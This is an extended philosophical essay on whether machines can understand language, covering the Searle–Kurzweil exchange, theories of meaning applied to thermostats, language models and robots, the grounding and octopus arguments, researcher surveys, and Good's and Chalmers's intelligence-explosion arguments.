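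Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, tries to derive intrinsic minds from observer-relative ones. One ability people attribute to each other is the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings. A machine with this ability could attribute them to itself, so its mind would no longer depend on outside observers. Searle had already remarked that programming his computer to print "I am conscious" would not make it conscious. Moravec has a much richer ability in mind, but his argument faces a similar problem. If a machine's statements about other things have meaning only because people interpret them, the same is true of its statements about itself. Self-attribution helps only if the machine can already mean something by what it says, and Searle denies that it can.

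Moravec also accepts that there are minds in the moving particles of a rock, because he holds that a mind exists wherever a physical pattern can be interpreted as one. Most people would take this consequence as a refutation of his view. He says these interpretations are too complex for anyone to carry out, so the beings in the rock can't affect us. Kurzweil's defenders don't have to accept minds in rocks, because Chalmers and Block's reply about the wall works for rocks too.

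### Whether a lack of understanding would show

Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999 with Searle's answer. He first accused Searle of circular reasoning, saying he assumes that the man understands nothing because "he is just a computer" and then concludes that computers understand nothing. Searle did use those words about the man in the Chess Room. But he answered that his premise is only that he doesn't know Chinese, and that carrying out a program wouldn't teach him any. Searle is right that this isn't circular, because someone can agree that he knows no Chinese without having any opinion about computers.

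Kurzweil also finds a contradiction in the story. The computer supposedly answers questions in Chinese convincingly without understanding the language, but he argues that anything without that understanding "will quickly be unmasked by a competent interlocutor". He used the argument again in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Murphy (2015), in *Kurt Kurzweil's Systemhood Argument vs. Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, quotes him as saying that the system must understand Chinese because otherwise it could not answer convincingly.

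Searle's story contains a contradiction only if convincing answers are impossible without understanding, and he invented the room to challenge that assumption. Kurzweil's claim is more useful as a prediction about real programs. A program that relies on tricks will probably fail if someone questions it for long enough, so one that keeps succeeding probably relies on more than tricks. Kurzweil says such a program would have to be as complex as a human brain. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the program understands, since a system can be extremely complex without understanding anything.

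Murphy takes Kurzweil to be a kind of behaviourist who equates understanding with giving the right answers. He objects that, on this view, a thermometer would have to understand heat, because it gives the right "answer" to every temperature. This is unfair to Kurzweil, because his test involves a competent questioner, and a thermometer would fail as soon as the questioner asked about anything other than the temperature. Murphy's other objection is better. He asks why putting a man and a rule book together should produce understanding if neither has any.

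### The processor and the pattern

In his letter, Kurzweil draws an analogy with the brain. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do", he writes, because his understanding consists in vast patterns of connections between them. In his version of the systems reply, the man is only the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. The understanding, he argues, is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it.

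He thinks the story seems convincing partly because it hides the size of the task. The man would need millions of years to follow a program billions of pages long. Moravec estimates that each second of intelligent conversation would take 50,000 years of work, so a one-minute answer would take three million years.

Searle replies that he never thought a man could really do this. He argues that handling symbols does not produce meaning, even over billions of steps. He says that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer can't either.

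The comparison with neurons shows that the man's ignorance alone doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding. But Searle has given a reason for that ignorance, and if the reason is correct, it applies to the system too. Kurzweil therefore has to say what the system has that the man lacks. He says it is the overall pattern, but he doesn't explain how a pattern of symbols comes to mean anything. Moravec says that computer scientists work with meaningful patterns every day. A pattern in a computer's memory can represent a number, text or, in a weather simulation, air pressure. Searle could agree and point out that a programmer decided what each of these patterns would mean.

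Kurzweil's book also suggested that neural networks escape the argument because they imitate the brain and don't manipulate symbols. Searle answers with the Church-Turing thesis, which says roughly that a simple symbol-manipulating machine can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. Such a machine can therefore compute whatever a neural network computes. This shows that the two can produce the same outputs, but not that they have the same internal organisation. Someone who thinks, as the Churchlands do, that the kind of computation matters could accept Searle's point and still expect the network to understand more.

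### An artificial stomach and a pocket calculator

In his review, Searle also argues that Kurzweil confuses simulating a process with duplicating it. A simulation models the process in symbols, whereas a duplicate has the same effects as the process. Nobody thinks that a perfect computer simulation of the stomach could digest a pizza, and Searle sees no more reason to think that a simulated brain would be conscious.

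Kurzweil answers in The New York Review of Books that he means a third thing, a "functionally equivalent re-creation". A well-designed artificial stomach, he argues, could digest pizza. Surgeons already fit people who are deaf or have Parkinson's disease with devices that take over the work of parts of the nervous system. He wants to re-create the causal powers of the whole brain in the same way.

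According to Searle, Kurzweil's talk of a functionally equivalent re-creation of the brain is ambiguous between simulation and duplication, because Kurzweil doesn't say which function the re-creation has to perform. Searle's pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him at producing answers to arithmetic problems, and is even better at it, but it isn't equivalent at producing the conscious thoughts he has while he works out a sum. An artificial brain that only has to behave like a real one may be no more than a simulation. A duplicate would also have to cause the same conscious states, and its behaviour alone doesn't show that it does.

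Searle is right about the phrase. The artificial stomach sounds convincing because everyone agrees on what a stomach does, but people agree less on what understanding is. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability will say that a machine with that ability has duplicated understanding. Searle's example also favors him too much, because a calculator can do so little. A machine that could also explain its answers, find the mistake in a faulty proof and teach a child to add would do most of what people do when they understand arithmetic. Searle's objection would then depend entirely on the machine's lack of conscious thoughts.

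Kurzweil's medical examples don't fully support his argument. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve, and the patient's own brain does the rest. Kurzweil asks what would stop doctors from replacing the whole brain this way, bit by bit, without the patient losing consciousness. Searle answers that this abandons the book's main thesis, that "We will be software, not hardware". An implant for Parkinson's disease is hardware, and it affects the brain however anyone interprets it. Searle contrasts this with Kurzweil's example of using DNA strands to plan a salesman's route between cities, where the strands stand for cities only because people interpret them that way. This is a good reply to Kurzweil's book, but it doesn't solve Pylyshyn's puzzle about gradual replacement.

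### Chemicals in place of symbols

Kurzweil replied to Searle at greater length in "Locked in His Chinese Room", a chapter of the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). He argues there and in *The Singularity Is Near* that Searle's reasoning would also show that human brains don't understand anything. Searle had written that a computer's symbols are "quite meaningless" and that the computer just shuffles them. Kurzweil replaces the computer with the brain and the symbols with concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. By the same reasoning, these chemicals are meaningless and the brain just shuffles them. Since people do understand things, he concludes that the reasoning must be flawed.

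Kurzweil's comparison between a program's symbols and neurotransmitters is effective against the view that a system can't understand if its parts mean nothing, which also made Leibniz's mill seem convincing. But Searle also argues that computation consists entirely in handling symbols according to their form, whereas neurotransmitters work through their chemistry. In his view, we already know that the brain's chemistry produces consciousness, but we don't know that formal symbols do. To defend the comparison, Kurzweil would have to deny, as Dennett and Chalmers do, that a running program is purely formal.

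### Watson and *Jeopardy!*

In February 2011 an IBM computer called Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues often involve wordplay. One opponent, Ken Jennings, had once won 74 games in a row. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Jennings wrote on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". According to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a promotion the year before had claimed that Watson "understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity".

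Searle responded in *The Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Warthen reproduces the main passage in *Just FYI*. In it, Searle puts himself back in the Chinese Room and says that "no computer, qua computer, has anything I do not have". Searle sums up the argument as "Symbols are not meanings."

The headline of Searle's article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", is true in the sense that Watson presumably felt nothing when it won. It is doubtful in another sense, because Watson's program used the players' scores to decide how much to bet and so contained information about who was ahead. Searle would say that this was information only for the engineers.

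Kurzweil thought that Watson showed real progress towards understanding language. Ridley, a columnist who discussed *How to Create a Mind*, mentions a clue about a long, tiresome speech delivered by a frothy pie topping, to which Watson correctly responded "meringue harangue". When critics said that Watson only analysed statistics, Kurzweil replied that people also resolve ambiguities by weighing how likely each interpretation is. This is a good answer to the complaint about statistics, but Searle's objection was different. He could accept that brains weigh probabilities and say that they must also do something else. Kurzweil's answer to Searle was still that the man in the Chinese room is only the processor.

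Watson also made a mistake that bears on Kurzweil's earlier argument about unmasking. One clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human players correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. The New Atlantis (2011) explains that no words in the clue or the category were strongly associated with Chicago, and adds that anyone who knew about Toronto's airports would know that Toronto isn't in the United States. One bad answer doesn't prove that Watson understood nothing, since people make silly mistakes too. But a competent questioner would look for this sort of mistake, and no one on *Jeopardy!* could ask Watson a follow-up question.

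Kurzweil (2013) himself noted that answers on Jeopardy! are generally brief. The match was therefore too easy to show that Watson understood English by the standard of Kurzweil's 1999 letter, and no match could have shown it by Searle's standard.

### What they agree on

In his letter, Kurzweil attributes to Searle the view that "you can't be conscious if you don't squirt neurotransmitters". Searle replied by quoting his own review, where he had again allowed for a mind with some other chemistry. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, mentions silicon chips and vacuum tubes as possible materials. Both men therefore believe that the brain is a machine and that people might one day build another machine with a mind, but they disagree about whether running the right program would be enough.

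Searle and Kurzweil also agree that Deep Blue did not play chess the way Kasparov did. Kurzweil says that human thinking depends on millions of simultaneous chaotic processes, which let people recognise very subtle patterns. But as Searle reminded him, he said in his book that Deep Blue could be described as "thinking through the implications of each move".

Neither Searle nor Kurzweil thinks that outside observation can prove whether a machine is conscious. Kurzweil writes that objective measurement cannot "penetrate subjective experience", and Searle says he can't prove that his computer, or even his chair, isn't conscious. Kurzweil expects people to eventually believe machines that say they are conscious, but Searle thinks such statements are no evidence once we know that the machine works by manipulating symbols.

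Surprisingly, Searle and Kurzweil agreed that researchers should study the brain. Searle said that more computing power "moves us not one bit closer" to a conscious machine, while Kurzweil called computing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. Kurzweil wanted to reverse engineer the brain by examining it in microscopic detail and re-creating its processes. Searle said that anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine should first find out how the brain produces consciousness and then build something equally effective, as engineers did with the artificial heart. Kurzweil expected this work to succeed within decades, but Searle thought that neurobiology was still in its infancy and complained that Kurzweil's book said almost nothing about how the brain works.

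## Theories of meaning applied to machines

Neither Kurzweil's patterns nor Searle's causal powers explain why a state is about a kettle and not a toaster. Philosophers have proposed several theories to explain this, mostly with people and animals in mind, but the theories also have consequences for machines.

### One sentence and three machines

The thermostat in an electric kettle contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and cuts off the power. A language model trained only on text produces the sentence "the kettle is hot" after a user types that the kettle has just boiled. A robot with a camera and a heat sensor finds the kettle on a table, keeps its hand away and produces the same sentence. Is anything inside these machines about the kettle being hot, in the way that a cook's belief is?

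A theory of meaning also has to allow for mistakes. A cook can believe the kettle is hot when it is cold, and her belief is still about the kettle's temperature. If a state could be about something only when that thing was there, no belief could be false.

The main theories give different answers, roughly as follows.

| Theory | Thermostat | Text-only model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and information | About heat, but not about kettles | Probably about the word "kettle" | About the kettle, if kettles normally set off the state |
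| Functions | Yes, because of its designers' purpose | Depends on what its training rewarded | Yes, if learning gave the state that job |
| Inferences | No | Largely yes | Only if it can also reason about kettles |
| Intentional stance | In a very thin sense | Yes, at least within one conversation | Yes |
| Consciousness | No | Only if the model is conscious | Only if the robot is conscious |

### Causes and information

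The simplest idea is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, as smoke is a sign of fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1

and the probability would be lower given *k* alone, where *k* is what the receiver already knows. If only a hot kettle could bend the strip, a bent strip makes it certain that the kettle is hot, so the strip carries that information.

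But a hairdryer pointed at the strip would bend it too. If that can happen, the probability is below 1, and the strip carries at most the information that the kettle *or* a hairdryer is hot. That information is true whichever one bent the strip, so the strip can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Dretske suggested that what a signal means depends on a learning period, and that mistakes happen only afterwards. Fodor objected that a hairdryer would have bent the strip during the learning period as well, if anyone had used one.

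Fodor's own solution is that a thought's link to its mistaken causes depends on its link to what it is about, but not the reverse. On a dark night, a cow may make someone think "horse", but only because horses make them think it too. Horses would still do so if cows never did. Fodor concludes that the thought is about horses and that the cow causes a mistake. The strip fails this test because a hairdryer would bend it even if kettles didn't, so its state is about heat at most.

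The text-only model is a harder case. Kettles affect its states indirectly, by leading people to write about them. But suppose everyone started calling toasters "kettles" and engineers retrained the model on the new texts. The states that now go with the word "kettle" would then depend on toasters, while a cook's thoughts about kettles would still be about kettles. This suggests that the model's states are about the word. The theory suits the robot better, because kettles themselves set off its state, and it would probably mistake a jug for a kettle only because the jug looks like one. However, Fodor never gave a convincing account of why one connection depends on the other. Critics suspect that cows make people think "horse" only because that thought is already about horses, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

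### Functions

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who draws on evolutionary biology, starts from the fact that a thing can fail to do its job. A heart is for pumping blood even if it has stopped. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she applies this idea to representation. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark moving things, including lead pellets that an experimenter throws. The state that triggers the tongue has survived in frogs because it led to food often enough, so its job is to indicate food. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if pellets are now more common than flies.

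This theory allows for errors much more easily than Dretske's definition. The thermostat's designers installed the strip to cut the power when the kettle is hot, so if a hairdryer trips it, the strip has misrepresented the kettle. But this function comes entirely from the designers, and someone like Searle would call it observer-relative. A robot that learned by trial and error to avoid hot kettles has a better claim to a function of its own, because its state survived the training because kettles were hot when the state occurred, whether or not anyone had planned it.

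Training gives a language model a history of selection too, but it selects for predicting text. If writers often claim that a watched kettle never boils, training favors a model that predicts those words, even though the sentence is false. So the model's states may have the function of indicating what people write about kettles, which is often but not always true.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate would talk just as he did, but Millikan's theory implies that none of its states would be about anything, because it has no history. The same would be true of a model whose parameters appeared on a disk by accident, even if it answered every question exactly as a trained model does. Millikan accepts this kind of result, but many philosophers reject it because they think that what someone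 means now can't depend on how they came into existence.

### Inferences

According to inferential-role theories, a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. "The kettle is hot" follows from "the kettle has just boiled", supports "don't touch it" and rules out "the kettle is full of ice". The bent strip only opens a switch, so it has nothing like this content. Language models handle such inferences well. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the models capture important parts of meaning in this way. On this theory, a robot that could avoid hot kettles but make no inferences about them would understand less than a language model that could make those inferences without ever having encountered a kettle.

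Error is again a problem. Someone who infers from "the kettle is hot" that it is safe to touch may be making a mistake, or may mean something else by "hot". If every inference people make were part of what they mean, none could be a mistake. No two people would mean the same thing by "hot", either, since no two make exactly the same inferences.

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that meaning depends on which inferences a community treats as correct. A person who says that the kettle is hot takes on a commitment, so other people can ask for reasons and stop trusting someone who never has any. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses this account to argue that the meaning in a conversation with a language model comes entirely from the human side. People decide whether the output is correct, they are accountable for what happens, and the output counts as a reason only if they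 accept it as one. If a cook burns her hand because a model's output wrongly described the kettle as cold, she can blame herself or the company that provides the model, but on this view the model has not broken a commitment.

Fenoglio adds that a more capable model would make no difference, because taking on commitments means having a position in a social practice, which no test of ability can detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. His account is plausible for responsibility but less convincing for meaning, because a three-year-old who shouts that the kettle is hot means it, although nobody holds her to account as they would an adult. Brandom's defenders could say that adults are already teaching her to give reasons. But people also correct language models and ask them for reasons, so Fenoglio has to explain why only the child takes part in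 the practice.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's approach starts from how people predict a system's behaviour. One can predict a chess computer from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real.

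Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has very simple beliefs. But the same device could control a bathtub or an oven, so nothing about it makes its belief one about kettles. He imagined adding more senses and ways of acting until the device fitted only one kind of situation. The robot is closer to that point than the thermostat. The language model's behaviour is also easy to predict by attributing beliefs to it. If it reads that the kettle has boiled, it will probably advise caution. But if another user types that the kettle has been in the fridge, the same model will treat the kettle as cold. It is therefore more natural to attribute the belief to the model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

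People readily adopt the intentional stance. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an experiment in which viewers of an animation saw moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. They also discuss ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s to which users attributed understanding. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Dennett could agree that people often attribute beliefs on poor evidence. But he could not accept that a system might fit the attribution in every situation and still have no beliefs, which most of his critics think possible. Block made the point in 1981 by imagining a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible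 conversation. The machine would pass Dennett's test without thinking.

Dennett's theory also has trouble with mistakes, because the strategy assumes that a system believes roughly what it should. If the robot picks up a hot kettle, an observer can say that it wrongly believes the kettle is cold, that it doesn't mind damage, or that the strategy has failed. Further behaviour may settle which description works best, but Dennett accepts that sometimes nothing will.

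### Consciousness

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A sleeping cook still believes that kettles get hot, because she could bring the belief to mind. The thermostat cannot bring anything to mind, so the state of its strip is not about anything. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, among others, later developed a related view called phenomenal intentionality. On this view, an experience is about something by its nature, and other states are about things only through their connection with experience. Part of the experience of seeing a kettle, for example, is that a kettle seems to be there.

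These views can explain mistakes without extra assumptions, because a kettle can look hot when it isn't. It is less clear how they explain why an experience is about a kettle rather than a perfect replica, since the two would look the same. They also have difficulty with abstract thoughts. Thinking that a company is bankrupt may feel much like thinking that it is insolvent, or like nothing in particular. For machines, these views replace the question of whether a machine means anything with the harder question of whether it is conscious. Adding a camera to a language model would help only if it made the model conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

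### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how a machine's symbols could have meanings that didn't depend on the people who interpret them. The words in a book have meaning only because of what is in its readers' heads, and Harnad thought the same was true of a computer's symbols.

Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so they never reach anything that tells them what a word means. Harnad thinks the task is difficult but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of their own language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. But he thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and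 that a mind made only of symbols would be in the same position as someone trying to.

Fodor answered that the symbols have to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad replies that finding the right way is almost the whole problem. If a machine can reason about kettles but can't tell one from a jug, adding a camera won't be enough to teach it the difference. He therefore proposes to build meaning from the bottom up. The machine first forms copies of what reaches its senses, which it uses to judge how alike two things look. From these copies it learns the features that separate one category from others, such as horses from donkeys, and attaches a name to each category. It can then combine names to learn new words. If it has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

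In Harnad's proposal, meaning requires both the sensory copies and the ability to combine names systematically. The copies alone mean no more than the image in a camera does. The thermostat meets neither condition, but the robot with the kettle might meet both. Words such as "although" and "justice" are harder for his proposal to explain, because they don't name anything with a distinctive appearance.

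Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to connect names with sensory input. A text-only language model uses a neural network but applies it only to words, without the sensory input Harnad wanted the network to connect them to.

### The octopus

Thirty years after Harnad, two computational linguists applied this worry to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the observable marks or sounds of a language, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and what speakers want to communicate with them:

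*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are about things outside language. To understand an expression *e* is to work out the intent *i* behind it. A text-only model is trained on many members of *E* but none of *I*. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two sets are related, however much text it is given.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and never sees the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A describes a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks what B thinks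 of it. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar exchanges, and A may be satisfied. But he doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so he could never build the catapult. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

On this account, A supplied the meaning of the earlier conversation herself. She assumed that B was writing and interpreted the replies accordingly, as ELIZA's users did with theirs.

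Besides making a claim of principle, Bender and Koller predict that a form-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice about bears, partly because their training data, unlike the cable, contain a great deal about bears and sticks. But Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text doesn't matter, since people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. He wouldn't have to if he could learn general methods, like the one for multiplication in Choi's rule book.

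Bender and Koller's claim of principle does not depend on how well the octopus performs. They consider programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their argument, but they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply makes it hard to see what result could count against them.

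Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They say it couldn't, because the code doesn't show what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn what Java means from these tests, provided that its developers had enabled it to interpret them. In this case, text supplies some of the connection to meaning that it was supposed to lack. A story in which someone touches a kettle and burns a hand might do the same for "hot", although a burn, unlike a program's output, can't itself be text.

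### Replies to the octopus argument

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), question what Bender and Koller demand of a speaker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could. A word's history of use can connect it to a thing even if a particular speaker can't recognise it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer in the same way, because the texts it learns from are part of a history that leads back to actual trees and kettles. Likewise, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though he couldn't pick one out.

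This is a strong reply to the claim that a text-only model has no connection with the world, but it doesn't show that the model belongs to the community as Putnam did. He intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, and a parrot that repeats the word presumably has no such intention. Reference also differs from linguistic understanding. Someone who knows only that an elm is a kind of tree can refer to elms while understanding the word poorly.

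In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière base meaning on function instead. The title refers to vectors because language models work with them rather than with Harnad's symbols. They argue that a vector is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a selection process gave it the function of doing so. They agree that training a model to predict text may not be enough. But in later training on human feedback, people compare answers, and a procedure adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If the raters reject the claim that a freshly boiled kettle is safe to touch, training changes the model partly because such kettles are hot. On this view, a model's vectors can be about the world even if the model has no camera or body.

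One objection is that raters reward what they believe or enjoy reading, so the model's states may have the function of pleasing raters rather than tracking the truth. Which function they have may depend on the topic, because raters are rarely wrong about kettles but often wrong about medicine. The training also concerns kettles in general, so it could give the model a state about boiled kettles being hot but would not connect the model to the kettle in the user's kitchen. Bender and Koller write that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data reflect what speakers intend, so they never denied that extra signals could help. Mollo and Millière are therefore mainly arguing that current models already have such data.

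Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, separates the meaning of sentences from the contents of minds. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), he asks whether models meet the conditions that theories of language, including Millikan's, set for using words meaningfully. According to Millikan, people keep using a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. "Kettle" has survived because it directs people's attention to kettles. When a model produces "the kettle is hot", it copies these earlier uses, so its sentence can have the usual function and meaning even if the model has no beliefs. Harnad could accept much of this, since he never denied that the sentences in a book are meaningful. Grindrod's argument makes it difficult to call a model's output meaningless, but it doesn't establish whether the model understands that output.

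### Bender's later position

Bender kept her view as the models improved. In 2021 she and three colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. Fenoglio (2026) still treats her position as one pole of the debate, opposite the view that language models are emerging cognitive agents.

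Fewer systems are now trained only on form. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" for systems that may also process images and commands to other software, and defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts. If a model can read the thermometer in a smart kettle, the kettle's temperature helps cause the sentence the model produces. The octopus argument then no longer applies in its original form, although Searle's answer to the robot reply still does.

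### What researchers think

Two polls give some idea of whether researchers in the field think machines can understand language. The earlier one, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), surveyed people who had recently published on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, 327 of them responded. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure was 67% for a model that also had access to images or sensor data, so a good number of respondents seem to have thought that grounding matters.

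Agreement differed widely between groups, despite the even split overall. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional society, so a majority of a more representative sample might well have disagreed. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so a functionalist and a follower of Searle could have given opposite answers while agreeing about everything a model can do.

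Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, report a later poll with 303 complete responses from researchers in several fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. The poll ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Respondents were asked which of 13 criteria of intelligence current language models lack, and only 36% selected language understanding. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that opinion has changed since 2022.

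It may have, but the two results are hard to compare. The earlier poll asked what a text-only model could ever do, and the later one asked what systems such as ChatGPT lack now. Leaving a box empty also doesn't mean that a respondent thinks a model understands. Only 53% ticked embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body. About 71% of the respondents did not consider current models intelligent. At least a third of them must therefore have denied that the models are intelligent without ticking language understanding as something they lack.

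## Whether the Singularity argument needs machines that understand

Searle and Kurzweil disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind. The forecast that machines will drive progress out of human reach is a separate claim. The best-known argument for it predates Kurzweil's books and comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War.

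### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

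Good's argument takes up a few sentences, doesn't mention meaning or understanding, and depends only on what the machine can do. Yet he spends much of the paper on meaning because he thinks engineers could hardly afford to build the machine without it.

Suppose people can express any proposition in 100 different sentences, and a machine stores the sentences but not what they mean. It needs 100 entries for each proposition. To connect "the kettle has boiled" with "the kettle is hot", it needs 10,000 links, one from each of 100 sentences to each of 100 others. A machine that stores meanings needs only one link. Good admits that 100 is a guess, but the saving would be large with almost any number. He suggests that meaning and understanding may have evolved because they are economical.

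Meaning also helps with new cases. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" just as "bus" does, even if they have never connected "ferry" and "fare" before. A machine that counts how often words occur together can't do this unless it also groups similar words.

Good considers the behaviourist view that the meaning of a statement is its effect on what people do. He thinks this is relevant to educating a robot but "hardly enough" for designing one, because the designer has to decide what goes inside. He therefore suggests representing the meaning of a statement *s* by the values of

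log [P(A | S, G, *s*) / P(A | S, G, not-*s*)]

Here A is a group of neurons, real or artificial, that might become active next. S is the sequence of groups that were active before, and G is the system's general state of readiness. The formula compares how likely A is to become active after the system hears *s* with how likely it is after the system hears that *s* is false. If hearing that the kettle is hot makes the group for "don't touch" eight times as likely to become active as hearing that it isn't, the value for that group is 3, using logarithms to base 2. The whole meaning of *s* is the set of values for every combination of A, S and G.

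Good's account of meaning would not have satisfied Searle, because it describes what a statement causes inside a system, and the rules in the Chinese Room also make some symbols lead to others. Good deliberately leaves out what the speaker intended, which Bender and Koller later made central to their definition. Good also doesn't think that engineers must solve the problems of semantics first, since a neural network might learn meanings from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. In his paper, meaning is a way of making ultraintelligence affordable. If engineers found another affordable way to get the same performance, his argument for the intelligence explosion would be unaffected.

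### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out Good's reasoning as explicit premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's and "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than the most intelligent human's. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
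2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also makes an exception for "defeaters", which are disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

He gives two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it much faster.

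The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Brain emulation is doubtful, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

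The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers assumes that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can make another that exceeds it by at least the same amount. Enough repetitions then lead to superintelligence. He calls this assumption a proportionality thesis and thinks it is the most promising target for critics. If the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%.

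In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved less than one. There may also be bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad says ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, whoever is working on them, so his objection applies equally whether or not machines understand what they are doing.

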